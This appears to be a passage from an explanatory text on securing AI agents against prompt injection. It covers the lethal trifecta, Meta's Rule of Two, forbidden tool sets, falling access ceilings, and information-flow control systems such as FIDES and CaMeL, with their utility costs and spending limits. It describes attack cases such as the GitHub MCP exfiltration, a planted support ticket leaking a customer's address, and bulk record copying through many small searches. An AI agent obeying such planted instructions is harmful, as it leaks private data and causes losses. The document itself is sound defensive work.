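*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker who controls some of the untrusted content can use prompt injection to make the agent fetch private data and send it out. This theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three capabilities.

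One tool or server can supply several of the capabilities. An email tool reads private messages, and it also reads untrusted ones because anyone can email the user. Willison describes an attack on GitHub's MCP server, which had all three capabilities. It could read public issues that an attacker might have written, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed the private data. Data can also leave in ways that are hard to notice, such as through an image that loads from the attacker's site or a link that the user clicks.

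The support agent has all three capabilities. The reporting agent has only two, because it reads tickets and customer records but sends its summary only to managers. If the company gave it fetch_page, it would have the third, even though that tool appears to only read data.

Willison distrusts products that filter out planted instructions, because catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security. He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. This protects only against data theft. A planted instruction to erase a customer's record could still work, because it needs no private data and sends nothing out.

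### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to harmful actions. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent. The support agent currently has all three, so the company would have to remove one:

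| Property removed | What the support agent could still do | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Carry out instructions typed by employees | Reading tickets |
| Sensitive systems and data | Answer general questions from the help pages | Looking up orders and paying refunds |
| Changing state and communicating | Draft replies and propose refunds | Acting without an employee's approval |

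The agent stays most useful if it drafts replies and refunds, but employees would then have to approve about 7,500 of them a month, which would bring back approval fatigue.

The rule also depends on what counts as a sensitive system. An agent that reads tickets and pays refunds can lose the company money without seeing any private data, so the payment service has to count as sensitive.

Meta allows an agent to change which two properties it has partway through a session. For example, it could research a question on the web without access to private data, then permanently lose outside communication and gain access to internal systems. Any instruction it picked up on the web would still be in its context, but the agent could no longer send anything out. Meta warns that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may approve a harmful action without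 reading it.

### Forbidding sets of tools

An ordinary ceiling can't express the Rule of Two. If it permits get_ticket with search_customers, and also permits get_ticket with post_reply, then it permits all three. The company needs a separate kind of rule:

```
never together:  get_ticket, search_customers, post_reply
```

The software can check this rule when someone sets up an agent. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, the model company doesn't let an agent combine database_read with sending outside email or making web requests. If a proposed set of permissions contains such a pair, the software removes the outbound permission. This restriction is stricter than the Rule of Two because it applies even if the agent never reads untrusted content, so it also limits an agent that tries to leak data on its own initiative.

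*Bounded Agents* (2026) checks forbidden combinations against the session's earlier actions, so an agent can hold all three tools as long as it doesn't use them in a forbidden combination. But someone has to write the combinations, and each of AgentDojo's four settings needed its own restrictions, method of classifying actions, and keywords for interpreting requests.

Dividing the tools among several agents can fail to satisfy the Rule of Two if the agents pass text to each other. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) examines a team of invoice-handling agents that breaks the rule even though each agent follows it. The email agent passes text from outsiders to the invoice agent, whose notes in a shared ledger then reach the agent that makes payments. The rule should therefore apply to everything that can reach an agent through the others. In the corrected design, no model reads anything an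 outsider wrote except fields that ordinary software has extracted.

### A ceiling that falls during a session

Instead of forbidding a combination in advance, the company can lower the session's ceiling when the agent reads something untrusted:

```
after reading untrusted content:
    session ceiling = min(session ceiling, read)
```

In the attack on Maria Lopez, the agent's access ceiling drops from write to read when get_ticket runs. The agent can still search for her address, but the enforcement point blocks the reply.

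In the 1970s, the computer scientist Kenneth Biba proposed a similar rule to protect data from corruption. Under Biba's low-water-mark policy, a program's integrity level falls to that of the least trustworthy data it has read, and the program can't change anything above its current level. This restriction applies even if the data was harmless, so the system doesn't have to check whether it was.

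This is much too strict for the support company. Every task starts with a customer's ticket, so every session would become read-only after one call, and the agent couldn't refund the broken kettle.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes a milder version that forbids only the combination of untrusted input, sensitive data, and an external or state-changing channel. An agent that has read a ticket could still answer a question about opening hours, but not after it has also looked up a customer. Each property stays attached to the session even after the agent gives up the tool that introduced it, because data such as the customer's address is still in the context. Sub-agents inherit the properties, and an agent can't clear them by requesting a new session. The system can't track data that the agent hands to an unrelated program.

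In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) measured how much less an agent gets done when its access ceiling falls during a conversation. They gave the whole conversation one label, which became untrusted as soon as the agent read untrusted data. The software then blocked consequential calls, though it still allowed some messages if every recipient was allowed to read their contents. No real attack in AgentDojo succeeded, but even when there was no attack, the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed fell from 84% to 42%, averaged over the four settings.

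### Tracking where each value may go

Information-flow control gives each piece of data its own label, which records whether the data is trustworthy and who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrustworthy if either piece was, and only people who may read both may read the result. Suppose the company allows staff and the customer concerned to read each record:

```
Maria's address:        staff, Maria
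ticket 4830:            staff, attacker
reply that uses both:   staff
```

The attacker isn't among the permitted readers, so the software refuses to send the reply. If Maria had opened the ticket herself, the reply would have gone through, because she is allowed to read both pieces. A risk class or an access ceiling can't distinguish these cases, because both involve the same tools.

A language model mixes everything in its context. If the context contains records about several customers, the software has to treat any reply as if it might use all of them, so soon only staff may read anything the agent writes. This problem is usually called label creep.

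FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, reduces label creep by hiding data from the model that plans the work. It could handle the kettle refund like this:

1. The agent calls get_ticket. FIDES stores the customer's text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text and answers the question "Does the customer want a refund?" with yes or no.
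3. The planning model sees that answer and proposes a refund on the order number that the employee typed.

A planted instruction could turn the "no" into a "yes", but it couldn't name another tool or order. The company has to accept this small influence in its policy. The planning model may also open the variable and read the whole text, but the conversation then becomes untrusted.

CaMeL, another system from 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a privileged model sees only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted sources. The software that runs the program tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks these tags against a policy before each tool call. Planted text can change a value in the program but can't add a step.

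However, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return. Such a plan works for "refund $40 on order 7731" but not for "sort out ticket 4812", where the right action depends on what the customer wrote.

Both systems reduce utility. These are the FIDES results with GPT-4o on AgentDojo tasks without attacks:

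| Protection | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| One label for the conversation | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES averaged 50%, better than a single label but far below the unprotected agent. Some of the loss came from the model's difficulty with variables. When Costa and colleagues used o1, a stronger reasoning model, utility in the travel setting rose from 41% to 68%. Other losses came from the policy working as intended, as in several bank tasks that require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

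Li and colleagues tested CaMeL alongside ToolFence. With Qwen3-max, CaMeL stopped every AgentDojo attack but lowered utility on tasks without attacks from 66.3% to 43.1%. On a subset of 200 cases, the agent took nearly 13 times as long with CaMeL as it did undefended. In AgentLAB, 35.2% of attacks still succeeded against CaMeL.

### Can an agent still do ordinary work?

These figures support the main objection to session-wide restrictions, that most useful agents have to read outside content. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that an agent may legitimately need to follow external documentation or release some sensitive information. An agent that becomes read-only after opening a web page or a ticket can't do either.

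*AgentKernel* (2026) argues that a single label per session is secure but impractical for interactive agents, so it labels each item in memory separately. The software then has to work out which sources each item came from. An attacker can write text that blurs the boundaries between sources, so some untrusted material may get a trusted label.

Dividing the work among agents also helps to a limited extent. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of tasks without a language model. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after the agent had seen some. Using more agents lowered this share, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But more agents also meant more connections to monitor, and labels kept spreading even when agents communicated only where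 the task required it.

Kolluri and colleagues reply that earlier studies made an unfair comparison because the unprotected agents acted freely, whereas many real products ask a person before every consequential call. They therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that an agent could finish without any approval. With o3-mini, an agent that had to ask about every consequential call finished 24.3%, FIDES finished 50.1%, and their own system, Prudentia, finished 59.1%.

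Prudentia gives the planning model the labels and policies so that the model can avoid steps that would need approval. Prudentia can also have a person endorse a piece of untrusted data once, so an email containing ten jobs needs one endorsement instead of ten approvals. This works well for a colleague's email but is risky for a stranger's ticket, because an employee who misses a planted instruction has approved everything that follows from it.

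The most informative recent result comes from Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*. Their system runs an agent's shell commands in a sandbox, records which files and websites each command reads, and checks the labels before anything leaves the sandbox. They tested it with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, three times each:

| Data the task needs | Completed without approvals | Completed with approvals |
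|---|---|---|
| Trusted and public | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Trusted and private | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Untrusted and public | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Untrusted and private | 6 of 27 | 21 of 27 |

The restrictions hindered only tasks that needed both untrusted and private data. More than half of the runs needed both, as does nearly everything the support agent handles.

Approvals recovered most of the lost work. Across all 17 tasks, Flowsh asked for 1.2 approvals per completed task, compared with 6.7 for an agent that had to ask about every call it couldn't prove safe. In 39 of 45 attacks, its first request concerned the attack, so the reviewer didn't have to go through harmless requests first. However, the reviewer in these tests was a program that always made the right decision, and a tired employee would miss some of the attacks.

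The support company can avoid much of the problem by replacing search_customers with get_author_record, which takes a ticket number and returns only the record of the customer who opened that ticket. The attacker behind ticket 4830 could then get only their own address. Employees who need to search all customers could use a separate session without post_reply. The new tool is enough for most tickets without labels on data, but it doesn't help when a customer legitimately asks about someone else's order, such as a gift.

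### When small calls add up

Repeated searches, like the run of fifty $90 refunds, can have the same effect as a forbidden call. If each search returns 20 records, an agent can copy a list of 10,000 customers in 500 searches, which the ban on export_customers was meant to prevent.

OpenAI suggests assessing an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome it can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. A company can calculate this for its issue_refund tool. Suppose the agent can pay a refund every five seconds, and legitimate refunds come to about 50 a day at $40 each, or $2,000 a day.

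| Limits on issue_refund | Most the agent can pay in a day |
|---|---|
| $100 per call | $1,728,000 |
| $100 per call and 20 calls an hour | $48,000 |
| $100 per call, 20 calls an hour and $4,000 a day | $4,000 |

The limit on each call barely restricts a program that can make 17,280 calls a day. A rate limit slows an attack and gives staff time to notice it. A daily total limits the loss directly, and here it still allows twice the usual number of refunds. Both also limit the damage from mistakes, such as when an agent keeps retrying a refund because it misreads the confirmation.

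The company has to choose what each total covers. An attacker can avoid a limit per ticket by opening more tickets. With a limit for the whole company, an attacker who uses up the $4,000 in the morning stops honest customers from getting refunds that afternoon, so the refund service should hold further refunds for an employee to review instead of refusing them. The service should also limit each customer. With a cap of $200 per customer per month, an attacker would need 20 customer accounts to take $4,000. The service should also refuse to refund more than the buyer paid for an order.

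ToolFence's use budgets work at a smaller scale, since each covers a single task. The company could similarly limit the agent to reading five customer records per ticket. Someone who opens a new ticket every day could still collect five records at a time, so searches also need a daily limit.
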